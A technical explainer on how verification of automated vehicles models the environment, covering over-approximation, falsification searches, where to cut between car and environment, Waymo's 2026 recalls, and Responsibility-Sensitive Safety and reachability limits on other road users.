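# Modelling the environment of autonomous vehicles for verification: sensor fidelity, uncertainty and over-approximation

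## What verification needs from a model of the environment

In the verification of automated vehicles, environment modelling means describing the part of the world that a self-driving car has to cope with: the road, the light and weather, other road users, and how all of this reaches the car's sensors. The model may be a set of equations or a simulator. Engineers need one because they cannot test a car on every street and with every pedestrian, and a mathematical proof covers only what someone has written down. They check the car against the model instead, so the result can be no more reliable than the model.

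Engineers first developed formal verification, the strictest kind of checking, for computer chips and software. It takes three inputs, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) labels S, E and Φ. S is a model of the system, E is a model of its environment, and Φ is the requirement, stated precisely enough that any run of the system either meets it or violates it. A program called a verifier then tries to determine whether S, running inside E, always meets Φ. It returns "yes", sometimes with a proof, or "no" with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step record of a run that violates Φ. In practice, a verifier may also reach no answer, because it runs out of time or its calculations are too coarse.

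### A car that has to brake

Much of the research uses the same example, an automatic emergency braking system. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), a neural network, a program trained on example images, detects whether there is an obstacle in the images from a forward-facing camera. A controller uses that result, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle to operate the brakes. Braking changes the images the camera records next, so the system is a closed loop. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, could replace the camera. The car under test is called the ego vehicle, and Φ is the requirement that it always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

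Φ is deliberately written in terms of distance alone, with no definition of what a van or a pedestrian looks like. Seshia and colleagues think such definitions are hard or even impossible to write for a component that recognises objects, so they advise engineers to state the requirement for the whole car.

The mechanics take two lines. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the situation by the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v, and update both every 0.05 seconds:

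d′ = d − 0.05 v

v′ = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

Here u is the braking command, between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). It is the difficult term because it depends on the network's output, which depends on the image, which depends on the colour of the obstacle, the angle of the sun and many other things. S contains the network, the controller and the two equations. E has to include everything the image depends on, and the camera too if the engineers put it in E rather than S.

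### Four runs of a toy system

A much smaller example illustrates the basic vocabulary. The ego vehicle is rolling towards a parked van, with a gap of 3, 2, 1 or 0 car lengths between them. At every step, a detector outputs "obstacle" or "clear". On "obstacle" the car stops for good, and on "clear" it rolls one length closer. The model has seven states: moving at a gap of 3, 2 or 1; stopped at a gap of 3, 2 or 1; and crashed at 0. The requirement Φ is that the car never crashes.

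Suppose the real detector sometimes misses the van at 3 lengths but never misses it from closer in. An exact model allows both outputs at 3 and only "obstacle" at 2 and 1. Such a model is non-deterministic, meaning that it lists what may happen without giving probabilities. It has two runs, one in which the car stops at 3 and one in which it stops at 2, and the verifier returns "yes".

A more cautious engineer might allow a miss at 2 as well. The model gains a third run, in which the car stops at 1. Since this never happens in reality, the model is now an over-approximation, which means it contains every real behaviour and some that cannot occur. The verdict is still "yes" and still correct, because the real runs are among the three that the verifier has checked. But if the engineer allows a miss at 1 too, a fourth run appears, with three misses in a row and a crash, and the verdict changes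 to "no". The crash is a spurious counterexample, a failure that is possible in the model but not in reality.

Leaving out real behaviour is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose that at dusk the real detector can miss the van at any distance, but the engineer keeps the two-run model. The verifier still returns "yes", and the car hits the van. The verifier is sound, meaning its "safe" verdict holds for every behaviour in the model, but the model omits the behaviour that led to the crash. A safe verdict applies to the street only if the verifier is sound and E leaves out nothing that matters to Φ.

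Verifiers for realistic systems over-approximate a second time, during the calculation, because they cannot list every possible run. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, prove the rule that justifies this. Let X(t) be the set of states the system can reach after t steps, and let A be the set of unsafe states. The verifier computes a larger set, X̂(t), which contains X(t) and is easier to describe. If X̂(t) and A share no state at any step, then neither do X(t) and A, so the system avoids every unsafe state. If X̂(t) does overlap with A, the overlap may lie entirely outside X(t), so the verifier has to tighten its calculation or leave the case open.

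### Proving safety and searching for crashes

Many teams run simulations and steer them towards failures instead of attempting a proof, a method known as falsification. Dreossi and colleagues did this for the braking system, with Φ relaxed to "no collision", starting speeds of up to 40 mph and gaps of up to 60 metres. Their car relied on radar within 30 metres and on the camera beyond that. They could not search every possible image, because there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 images of 1000 by 600 pixels. So they first ran the simulation with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. Where the car stopped safely with the first and crashed with the second, the real network's mistakes could matter, so they looked for actual mistakes only there.

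One of the crashes they found starts at 25 mph and 40 metres, with the obstacle car in the middle of the road and a dim image in which AlexNet, an image classifier, fails to recognise it. At the same speed but from 45 metres, a misclassification did no harm. In another crash, from 27 mph and 45 metres, moving the obstacle car to one side of the road was enough for the network to recognise it and the ego vehicle to stop. These results are concrete and useful to a developer, but they come from a very small E, which consists of a desert road and one stationary car, with three parameters for the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A search of this kind can find failures within that environment, and finding none gives some reassurance about the cases it tried.

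A proof covers every behaviour in the model, including those that simulation misses. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced a version of the braking problem that shows this difference. They replaced the camera with a neural network that generates small greyscale images for any given distance, and divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They found crashes in 3,463 cells by simulation and proved 2,669 safe, which left 3,868 undecided. In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues settled the rest, showing that 6,536 of the 10,000 cells are safe for every image the generator can produce and 3,464 contain a crash. The one additional crash was in a cell where 5,000 simulated runs had found none. They have also settled just over 80 percent of the cells in a colour version of the problem.

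The image generator affects the outcome in only about 30 percent of the grid of distances and speeds, which extends to 60 metres and 30 metres per second. With full braking, the modelled car loses 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 31 percent of the grid the obstacle is closer than that, and the car cannot avoid it whatever the camera shows. The modelled car also slows by 2.53 metres per second every second without braking, far more than a real car loses by coasting, and in roughly 39 percent of the grid this alone prevents the collision. Where the images do matter, the guarantee is only as reliable as the generator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for the substitute camera and that no theorem connects it to a real one.

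A proof and a simulation can unintentionally use different environments. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car with a neural controller avoids collisions in a single highway lane, for trips of any length and with varying reaction times and brake force. The proof also served as a test of E, because in doing it they discovered that the written specification of the task was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. They tried to repair the mismatch but still found many counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the simulated environment.

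### Why device drivers were easier

Formal verification has succeeded in industry with SLAM, a Microsoft verification engine that checks device drivers, the programs through which Windows operates hardware such as a printer or a disk. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, explain that a driver is not a complete program, because Windows calls it and it calls Windows, so the engineers wrote a stand-in for Windows to serve as E. Its upper part, the harness, calls any of the driver's entry points. Its lower part consists of stubs, simplified versions of the operating system's functions, which typically return either success or failure with no rule for choosing between them. This environment is non-deterministic and, ideally, over-approximate. Of the defects reported by the tool built on it, 90 percent were real for one of the two main families of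 Windows drivers and 98 percent for the other. During the development of Windows 7, the tool found 270 bugs in 140 drivers that other tools had already checked.

Spurious counterexamples did occur, but SLAM could often rule them out automatically. In one example, a driver acquires a lock if x > 0, does some work, and then releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM first checks a simplified copy of the driver that ignores x. This copy can skip the acquisition and still perform the release, which breaks the rule that a release must follow an acquisition. SLAM then traces that run through the original code and finds that x would have to be both positive and not positive. It adds the condition x > 0 to the simplified copy and, on the second attempt, proves that the driver obeys the rule.

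This works because the original code is there to consult. Traffic has no source code, so when a run of modelled traffic looks doubtful, somebody has to judge whether, for example, a cyclist could really behave that way. Windows also has a finite, documented list of functions through which it can affect a device driver. The protocols that keep copies of data consistent between processor cores, another classic success of verification, have a similarly limited environment, which amounts to a stream of read and write requests. When the Windows engineers could not express a rule naturally for a new driver interface, its designers tried to change the interface, an option no car maker has with traffic.

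### Three difficulties with traffic

Seshia and colleagues wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* for a 2016 workshop on safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University, revised it in 2017 and 2020, and published a further version in 2022. They argue that formal methods can provide strong guarantees for systems built on machine learning, provided researchers first solve five problems. Modelling the environment comes first in every version. In the 2020 version, the other four are stating requirements, modelling components that learn, making verification scale, and designing systems that are correct from the start. Their goal became more modest between 2016 and 2020, going from AI that is "provably correct" to "strong, ideally provable, assurances". In 2020 they also added that proof of unconditional safety would probably remain out of reach.

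The 2016 text treats the environment in a few paragraphs of continuous argument. Seshia and colleagues split it in 2020 into three named difficulties.

The "unknown variables" problem is that nobody can list everything in a street that might affect the car. A stub for Windows has a known set of return values, but the braking system's camera may pick up a mattress on the road or a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window. Even when the engineers know who and what is present, they know little at design time about how those people and objects will behave. The 2020 version adds that modelling a sensor such as lidar is itself a major technical challenge.

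"Modeling with the right fidelity" concerns how much behavior E should allow. The 2016 version of the paper warns that "non-deterministic or over-approximate modeling" would produce too many spurious bug reports. This is too sweeping if taken literally, since the toy model with three runs is both non-deterministic and over-approximate, and it gives the right answer. The more careful 2020 version accepts that over-approximation makes sound verification possible without a detailed model, and instead criticizes purely non-deterministic models of traffic, which allow far too much behavior. It also introduces probability. Many driving systems rely on some events being rarer than others, so E may need likelihoods, but likelihoods learned from data are estimates, and the model should represent their uncertainty. The 2022 version calls this difficulty "modeling uncertainty" and moves it to first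 place.

The remaining difficulty, human behaviour, changed least. There are people around the car and, if it is partly automated, a person at the wheel. Researchers have modelled them as non-deterministic processes, as random processes, and with models learned from data. The quality of the learned models depends on the data and on which features of behaviour the designer chose to record. Seshia and colleagues ask for guarantees about how accurately such models predict. The braking benchmarks use a stationary obstacle, so they don't need a model of human behaviour. If the obstacle were a pedestrian, E would have to include the possibility that the pedestrian might notice the car slowing and decide to cross.

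The 2020 version lists more difficulties than the 2016 paper and proposes more remedies. The 2016 paper's one principle for modelling the environment is to identify the car's assumptions about its surroundings and monitor them while it drives. The 2020 version keeps this as its answer to unknown variables, and adds models of people learned from data and models that combine probability with non-determinism. The latter include convex Markov decision processes, which can represent uncertainty about the probabilities. The 2016 paper discussed convex Markov decision processes only as a way to describe the car's learning components.

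## Where to draw the line between the car and its environment

In the braking system, information passes from the street through the camera, the neural network and the controller to the brakes. Engineers can draw the line between the system S and its environment E at any point along this path. S is the part they want to verify, and E is everything else, which may include parts of the car, such as the camera or even the neural network. The interface consists of the variables through which S and E affect each other.

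| Where the cut falls | What stays in S | Numbers describing one input |
|---|---|---|
| Scene parameters | camera, network, controller, vehicle | 3 in the desert-road search |
| Pixels | network, controller, vehicle | 1,800,000 |
| Object list | controller, vehicle | about 6 per object |
| Estimated distance | controller, vehicle | 1 |

The 3 variables in the top row are the sideways position, distance and brightness that Dreossi and colleagues changed in their search for crashes. An object list might give each object's type, two coordinates, heading, speed and length.

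### Describing the street itself

If S contains the whole car, camera included, then E is the street, including the position of the obstacle, the lighting and whether the road is wet. Failures at this level are easy to understand, because an engineer can picture a grey van 40 metres ahead at dusk and can often rebuild the scene. Modelling E requires a set of parameters that describe the street and a renderer, a program that computes the image a camera would take of the described scene. The network takes this image as input, while the road surface enters the model through the braking equations. Drawing the line here omits everything in the street that has no parameter and every optical effect that the renderer does not simulate.

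Picking positions at random does not produce a street. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, point out that a dozen cars placed at random would face sideways or backwards, or occupy the same space. They designed Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, to avoid this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a computer can draw as many concrete scenes from it as the engineers want. For the braking system, a program might look like this, after a line that loads the simulator's map and vehicles:

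```
param time = Range(17, 20) * 60
ego = Car
obstacle = Car offset by (Range(-1, 1), Range(20, 60)),
    facing Range(10, 20) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line picks a time between 5 and 8 pm, counted in minutes from midnight, and the second creates the ego vehicle. The rest places another car 20 to 60 metres ahead and up to a metre to either side, angled 10 to 20 degrees from the road's direction like a badly parked car. One draw might put the car 31 metres ahead at 5.40 pm, and the next 55 metres ahead at 7.15 pm. Scenic relies on a simulator to render the image, and the main experiments used the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

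Much of this scene comes from outside the program. Scenic's definition of a car puts the ego vehicle at a random point on a road, facing in the direction of traffic, and the obstacle's make and model are also defaults. Scenic also discards any scene in which objects overlap, extend beyond the map or are out of the ego vehicle's sight. The visibility rule makes sense for training a car detector. But scenes with a pedestrian hidden behind a van matter a great deal for a braking system, and Scenic discards them unless the engineer switches the rule off for that pedestrian.

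Scenic programs can also describe behaviour over time. In one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a car waits until the ego vehicle is within 15 metres, then sets off along its lane. At every time step, Scenic sends each road user's action to the simulator and reads back the new positions, so the waiting car can react to the ego vehicle. Engineers can add requirements, for example that no pedestrian comes near the waiting car before the ego vehicle does. Scenic discards every run that violates a requirement. Each requirement is therefore an assumption about the street, and engineers won't see any crash that occurs in a discarded run.

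Because a Scenic program has a precise mathematical meaning, it can serve as E in a formal analysis. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses it this way and also reproduces scenes on a test track. OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard, began as a format for scenarios that run the same way every time, and its 2.0 series added constraints on what may vary. *VAST* (2026) uses Scenic instead, so that its test tools for the driving software Autoware can draw scenes from probability distributions.

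VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit that searches such scenes for failures. It searches a semantic feature space, whose coordinates are facts about the scene instead of pixel values. For the program above, the coordinates are the time, the sideways offset, the distance and the angle, plus whatever the defaults vary. Each point is one scene. The search can ignore earlier results or use them to choose the next points. If it uses them, a monitor scores each run by how close it came to violating Φ, and the search moves towards points with worse scores.

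The VerifAI team used a Scenic program to recreate a March 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an automated car going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other until just before the impact. The team wanted to find out how early a simulated "smart intersection" must warn the ego vehicle, so they varied the starting positions and gave the vehicle a controller that brakes when it receives the warning. Because the ego vehicle needed no camera, the result concerns only timing and geometry.

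### Pixels and laser points

E can also output the sensor data itself. The street and the camera then both belong to E, and S begins with the neural network. The engineers know this S in detail, including every weight in the network, and don't need to model a lens inside it. But they must specify in E which images can reach the network, or which point clouds if the car uses lidar.

An environment E that delivers camera pictures is hard to specify. With three colour values per pixel, the camera has 256^(1000×600×3) possible pictures, a number with more than 4.3 million digits, and nearly all of them are coloured noise. If E may deliver any picture, the verifier can produce a crash by repeating noise that the network treats as an empty road, although no street would produce such a sequence. To rule this out, E needs one rule for which pictures go with an obstacle 30 metres away, and another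 for how each picture follows from the last, because an obstacle should look larger as the car approaches it. So the engineers need a renderer after all, or a trained image generator like the one that Cai, Fan and Bak used for their grid of 10,000 cells.

They lose the explanation for a failure. If 1.8 million colour values cause a crash, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the low sun or the van's paint was responsible, and may have no way to stage the scene on a test track. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) note that proofs about the network alone worked only for networks of modest size and covered only part of the possible inputs. They add that nobody knew how to turn such proofs into a strong guarantee for the whole vehicle. The more recent proofs for the braking system cover the whole vehicle,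 but they use small pictures from a generator.

### Lists of objects

In many driving systems, perception software condenses the sensor data into a list of objects, which the planning software uses to choose the car's actions. This list is much easier to handle than the sensor data. If engineers draw the line at this list, S contains the planner, the controller and the vehicle, while E contains the street, the sensors and the perception network. Simulations then don't need images, but E has to supply an object list for every moment, including the mistakes a real network would make, such as missing objects, invented ones, wrong positions and late entries.

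A simulation can leave out perception errors altogether. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenes and driving rules, includes an example program in which the ego vehicle drives straight across a randomly chosen four-way intersection with another car nearby. The program varies the other car's speed from 7 to 10 metres per second and the ego vehicle's braking from half to full strength. The ego vehicle brakes when any object comes within a set distance, which varies from 10 to 20 metres. The program reads the actual distance from the simulation, so the ego vehicle in effect has perfect perception. This is a reasonable way to test a planner, because any crash must then result from the planner's decisions or from a situation in which no braking could have prevented it. But a run without a crash is evidence of safety on a real street only to the extent that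 the real perception system's list of objects is correct.

Statistical models of perception can generate errors, but the causes are no longer modelled. On a real street, a low sun can make the network miss a van in every image for several seconds. An object list doesn't include the sun, so E has to reproduce the long run of missed detections without it. The format of the list also limits the information the planner receives. If each entry contains only a type, a position and a speed, the list can't record the depth of a puddle or the meaning of a hand signal.

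### One estimated distance

The braking example allows an even narrower interface, a single estimated distance to the obstacle, written d̂. Rounded to the nearest 10 centimetres, up to 60 metres, d̂ has about 600 possible values, while the number of possible pictures has millions of digits. S consists of the controller and the two equations of motion.

Păsăreanu and colleagues worked out this split for vehicles that rely on a camera, with an aeroplane taxiing on the ground as their case study. They divide the system into four components, which would work as follows in the braking car:

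1. The dynamics, meaning the equations of motion, produce the true state, here the distance d and the speed v.
2. The sensor combines the true state with the surroundings, such as the light, and produces a picture.
3. Perception turns the picture into an estimated state, here d̂.
4. The controller turns the estimate into a braking command, from which the dynamics produce the next true state.

The line separates the controller and the dynamics from the sensor and perception. The true state passes from the dynamics to the sensor, and the estimated state passes from perception to the controller.

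Păsăreanu and colleagues separate the controller and the vehicle's dynamics from perception and the surroundings because engineers can model the controller and dynamics far better. Verification tools have long handled controllers and equations of motion, but a perception network may have millions of parameters and no written specification, and the light changes randomly. The team therefore analyses the controller and dynamics by themselves. They first assume that every perception estimate equals the true value, which exposes errors unrelated to vision. Then they derive assumptions about the estimates under which the vehicle stays safe.

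This interface is convenient because we can check the car's braking with a short calculation, without rendering any images. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and the controller applies full braking once d̂ falls to 40 metres. At the deceleration used earlier, the car needs about 25 metres to stop, and Φ requires another 5. An estimate that is too short only makes the car brake early. If the estimate is never more than 20 percent too long, the true distance is still at least about 40/1.2, or 33 metres, when braking begins, and the car stops roughly 7 or 8 metres or more from the obstacle. If the estimate can be 40 percent too long, braking may begin at 40/1.4, or 29 metres, and the car then stops less than 4 metres from the obstacle, which violates Φ.

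The calculation cannot show whether the network stays within 20 percent at dusk, or in front of a white van against a white wall. If the interface were at the pixels, the real network would at least have processed whatever pictures E contained. Here the engineers assume the 20 percent limit, and also that there is one obstacle, that d̂ refers to it, and that the brakes always work equally well.

Such assumptions can interact, for example when it rains. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' scheme, the surroundings affect only the sensor, but for a braking car, rain both blurs the picture and lengthens the stopping distance. Engineers who check good estimates on a wet road and poor estimates on a dry one will miss the combination. They can cover it by letting E combine poor estimates with weak brakes at any moment, though this also allows combinations that may never occur.

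### Networks that output no object list

An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path, or steering and braking commands. It need not produce an object list or a d̂ on the way, so engineers may have nowhere to make those two cuts. They could cut after the network, at its commands, but S would then contain only the equations of motion, and the software that drives the car would be part of the environment. A proof about this S would cover only how the car responds to commands. Some end-to-end networks produce an object list as a by-product, for training or for display, but replacing it with a false list tests nothing if the network's decisions do not depend on the object list.

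The remaining places to draw the line are at the pixels or at the street. At every step, both require convincing sensor data that reflects what the car has just done, and most of the difficulty is in generating the images. Φ can stay as it is, because it refers to the true distance, which the simulator tracks. Scenic also remains useful because, as Chang and colleagues note, it supports tests of perception, prediction or planning separately and of end-to-end systems.

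In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for events that are almost impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or a meeting with an elephant (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, further training converts what Genie learned from flat video into lidar output for Waymo's own sensors. The camera and lidar data have to agree, because if the camera image contains an elephant and the lidar data an empty road, the car may fail due to a contradiction that the simulator created.

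### What nobody listed

Wherever engineers draw the line, they can deliberately vary only the features they have thought of. Another VerifAI experiment shows how much one feature can matter. The ego vehicle had to get round a broken-down car behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the vehicle began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the ego vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time, and the colour of the broken-down car. It found a scene in which the network failed to detect the cones because the car behind them was orange. The ego vehicle began to change lanes too late and crashed into the broken-down car.

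The search found this failure because somebody had listed colour as a variable. Otherwise the broken-down car might have been grey in every run, and more runs would not have exposed the problem. An unlisted variable is still present in the simulation, usually fixed at a value chosen by the simulator's designers. Later analysis is also unlikely to identify it as a cause of failure. VerifAI records failures in a table with one column for each listed feature and looks for features that correlate with failure, so it misses causes that were not listed. Simulators also limit which variables can be changed. In Grand Theft Auto V, Fremont and colleagues could change a car's colour but not its shape.

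Real incidents are one source of missing entries, and Chang and colleagues use a language model to help turn collision reports into Scenic programs. Generators like Waymo's are another source, since their images contain details that nobody specified. But engineers cannot systematically vary a detail they have not identified, and someone still has to think of including something as unusual as an elephant.

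### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Two of Waymo's recalls concern deep water and closed lanes, which a list of street features could easily omit. Waymo's reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describe what the cars did and what the company changed. They contain nothing about simulation, so the recalls do not show what Waymo's simulator lacked.

The flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The simulator that Waymo had presented in February could already produce a flooded residential area, as The Decoder reported. The public record does not show whether Waymo had simulated a flood on a faster road and found the car's reaction acceptable, or had never simulated one.

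The car had detected the water, and by Waymo's account the failure came after detection. A simulation that supplied a list of objects, without any images, might therefore have exposed the failure, provided the list had an entry for water that may be too deep.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the car's operational design domain on the day of the incident, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself. It changed its maps and added weather-related controls to keep cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding is high. After such a change, engineers could leave flooded roads out of E only if the maps and controls keep cars off every flooded road.

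The freeway recall is harder to classify as a failure of perception or of decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

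Engineers need different environment models to find these two faults. They can find wrong priorities with an object list and perfect perception, as long as the list can contain a construction zone. To find a failure to recognise cones or signs, they have to give the perception software sensor data that includes them. The report does not divide the seven May events between the two causes, and the remedy addressed both. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be in one.

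*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Waymo stopped freeway trips and issued a new recall for 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. The company attributes the problem to unusual circumstances, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The June software may have failed in the situations it was designed for, or the new closures may have differed from the earlier ones in a way nobody had listed.

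The other November recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. If a planner receives only a list of the objects currently in view, the list loses both the officer and the instruction when the officer is hidden. To reproduce this collision with an object list, engineers would need a list that can hold instructions and an E in which the person who gave an instruction can be hidden from the car.

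## Other road users and the cost of allowing every behaviour

Wherever engineers draw the line between the car and its environment, the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians belong to E, and somebody has to decide what the model lets them do. The most cautious choice is to allow everything that is physically possible, because E then omits nothing that could happen on a street. Seshia and colleagues argued in 2020 that a purely non-deterministic model of this kind makes verification "useless in practice". They put the argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

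1. Nobody knows at design time how other road users will behave, so a model without probabilities has to allow everything they are able to do.
2. Whatever the ego vehicle does, at least one of those behaviours nearly always ends in a collision.
3. The verifier therefore returns "no" for careful and reckless cars alike.
4. Most of the counterexamples are spurious, and there are too many for engineers to sort through.
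5. A check that every car fails does not help a developer to improve any of them.

### Why every two-way road fails

Let Φ be "no collision", since no car can stay 5 metres away from oncoming traffic. Suppose the model lets another car accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, roughly the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road. After t seconds, that car can be ½ × 8 × t² = 4t² metres from where it would have been at a constant speed. If the two cars would normally pass with 1.7 metres to spare, the oncoming car can cross this gap in 0.65 seconds, and at 20 m/s each, the cars come 26 metres closer in that time. Any oncoming car that starts further away than this can hit the ego vehicle, even if the ego vehicle stops, so the verifier returns "no" on every two-way road.

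A more realistic model of the other car changes little. Real cars cannot move sideways immediately, because the driver has to turn the wheel first, so the move takes somewhat longer than 0.65 seconds. But two cars that start 100 metres apart have 2.5 seconds before they meet, which is still ample time for the other car to move across.

Researchers who want to keep non-deterministic models accept that allowing every behaviour makes some ordinary driving impossible to prove safe. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, rejects a model that allows all physically possible behaviour, because passing an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road could then never count as safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, similarly point out that a car surrounded by other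 cars can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "spurious". The spurious crash in the toy system with the parked van could never happen, but an oncoming car can swerve, because drivers do fall asleep and cross the centre line. The resulting crash is possible, though it is rare and the ego vehicle may be unable to prevent it.

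Engineers can remove impossible behaviour from the model, such as a pedestrian running at 80 km/h, without weakening a "safe" verdict. But if they remove something possible, such as a sleeping driver, the verdict applies only to streets without one.

The argument therefore rules out a model with no restrictions, but a non-deterministic model with well-chosen restrictions may still be useful. Seshia and colleagues would add probabilities. Two other groups have instead limited what other road users may do, without using probabilities. One is at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and the other is around Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich.

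### A safe distance from the worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye change both Φ and E in their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Φ requires that the ego vehicle never cause a collision, but allows it to be in one that others cause. E lets other drivers make reasonable mistakes, and numerical limits define what counts as reasonable. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

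The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at speed v behind a leader at speed w. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate B. The ego vehicle keeps accelerating at a rate a for its whole reaction time ρ, and only then brakes at a rate b. It needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers while reacting, and the third is its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term, the leader's braking distance, because the leader also moves forward before it stops. If d is negative, the safe distance is zero.

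Take both cars at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle. It covers 10.25 metres while reacting and 36.75 while braking, which makes 47 metres. The gap it needs then depends on the leader's brakes:

| Hardest braking allowed for the leader | Leader's braking distance | Gap needed | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
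| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 22 m | about 2,700 |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 27 m | about 2,250 |
| no limit | 0 m | 47 m | about 1,400 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap. With no limit on braking, the leader can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle must then treat every car in front as if it were already standing still, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. In this example, allowing for such a stop cuts the lane's capacity by almost half.

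Ruling out hard braking is also risky. If the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 22 metres and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² after all, the ego vehicle may still be moving at almost 8 m/s when it hits the leader. The ego vehicle has no way to determine how hard the leader can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits, possibly with different values for wet or icy roads.

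The formula also sets a rule for braking. Once the gap falls below d, the ego vehicle must start braking at b or harder within its reaction time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle following this rule never hits the car ahead. When the gap becomes unsafe, the ego vehicle still has just enough room for the worst case, so it either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks. The vehicle can do this calculation for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, so heavy traffic does not make the proof harder.

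The proof excludes a leader that reverses. RSS has a separate formula for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. With the numbers above and equal braking, each car needs 47 metres, so the safe distance is 94 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for both directions of travel. It treats them separately, assuming that a car has to stop completely and change gear to switch between them. For cars in neighbouring lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, which also depends on how sharply the other driver may reasonably swerve. Under that limit, two cars can pass each other on a two-way road.

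The rules for the ego vehicle itself can also make it too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed. This is valid caution, but in most countries the car would hold up traffic.

### Predicting every legal movement

Althoff and colleagues calculate where each road user could go, instead of deriving a separate formula for each situation. A reachable set contains every state (position, speed and heading) that a road user can reach by a given time. The software uses this set to work out the area of road that the road user might occupy. If the ego vehicle's planned path never overlaps with any of these areas at the same moment, no behaviour in the model can lead to a collision. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification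 of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

The software computes over-approximations of these sets, and they grow fast. A car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction can be 4 metres from its expected position after one second and 100 metres after five. Koschi shrinks the sets with limits taken partly from physics and partly from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The main limits are below, each with an example of what it leaves out.

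| Limit on other road users | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking stay below a maximum | A car that hits a lorry and stops dead |
| Speed stays below the speed limit times a chosen factor | A driver fleeing from the police |
| Vehicles do not reverse | A driver backing up after missing an exit |
| Vehicles do not enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic | A sleeping driver who drifts across the road |
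| Vehicles give way where others have priority | A driver who jumps a red light |
| Vehicles behind the ego vehicle keep a safe distance | A tailgater |

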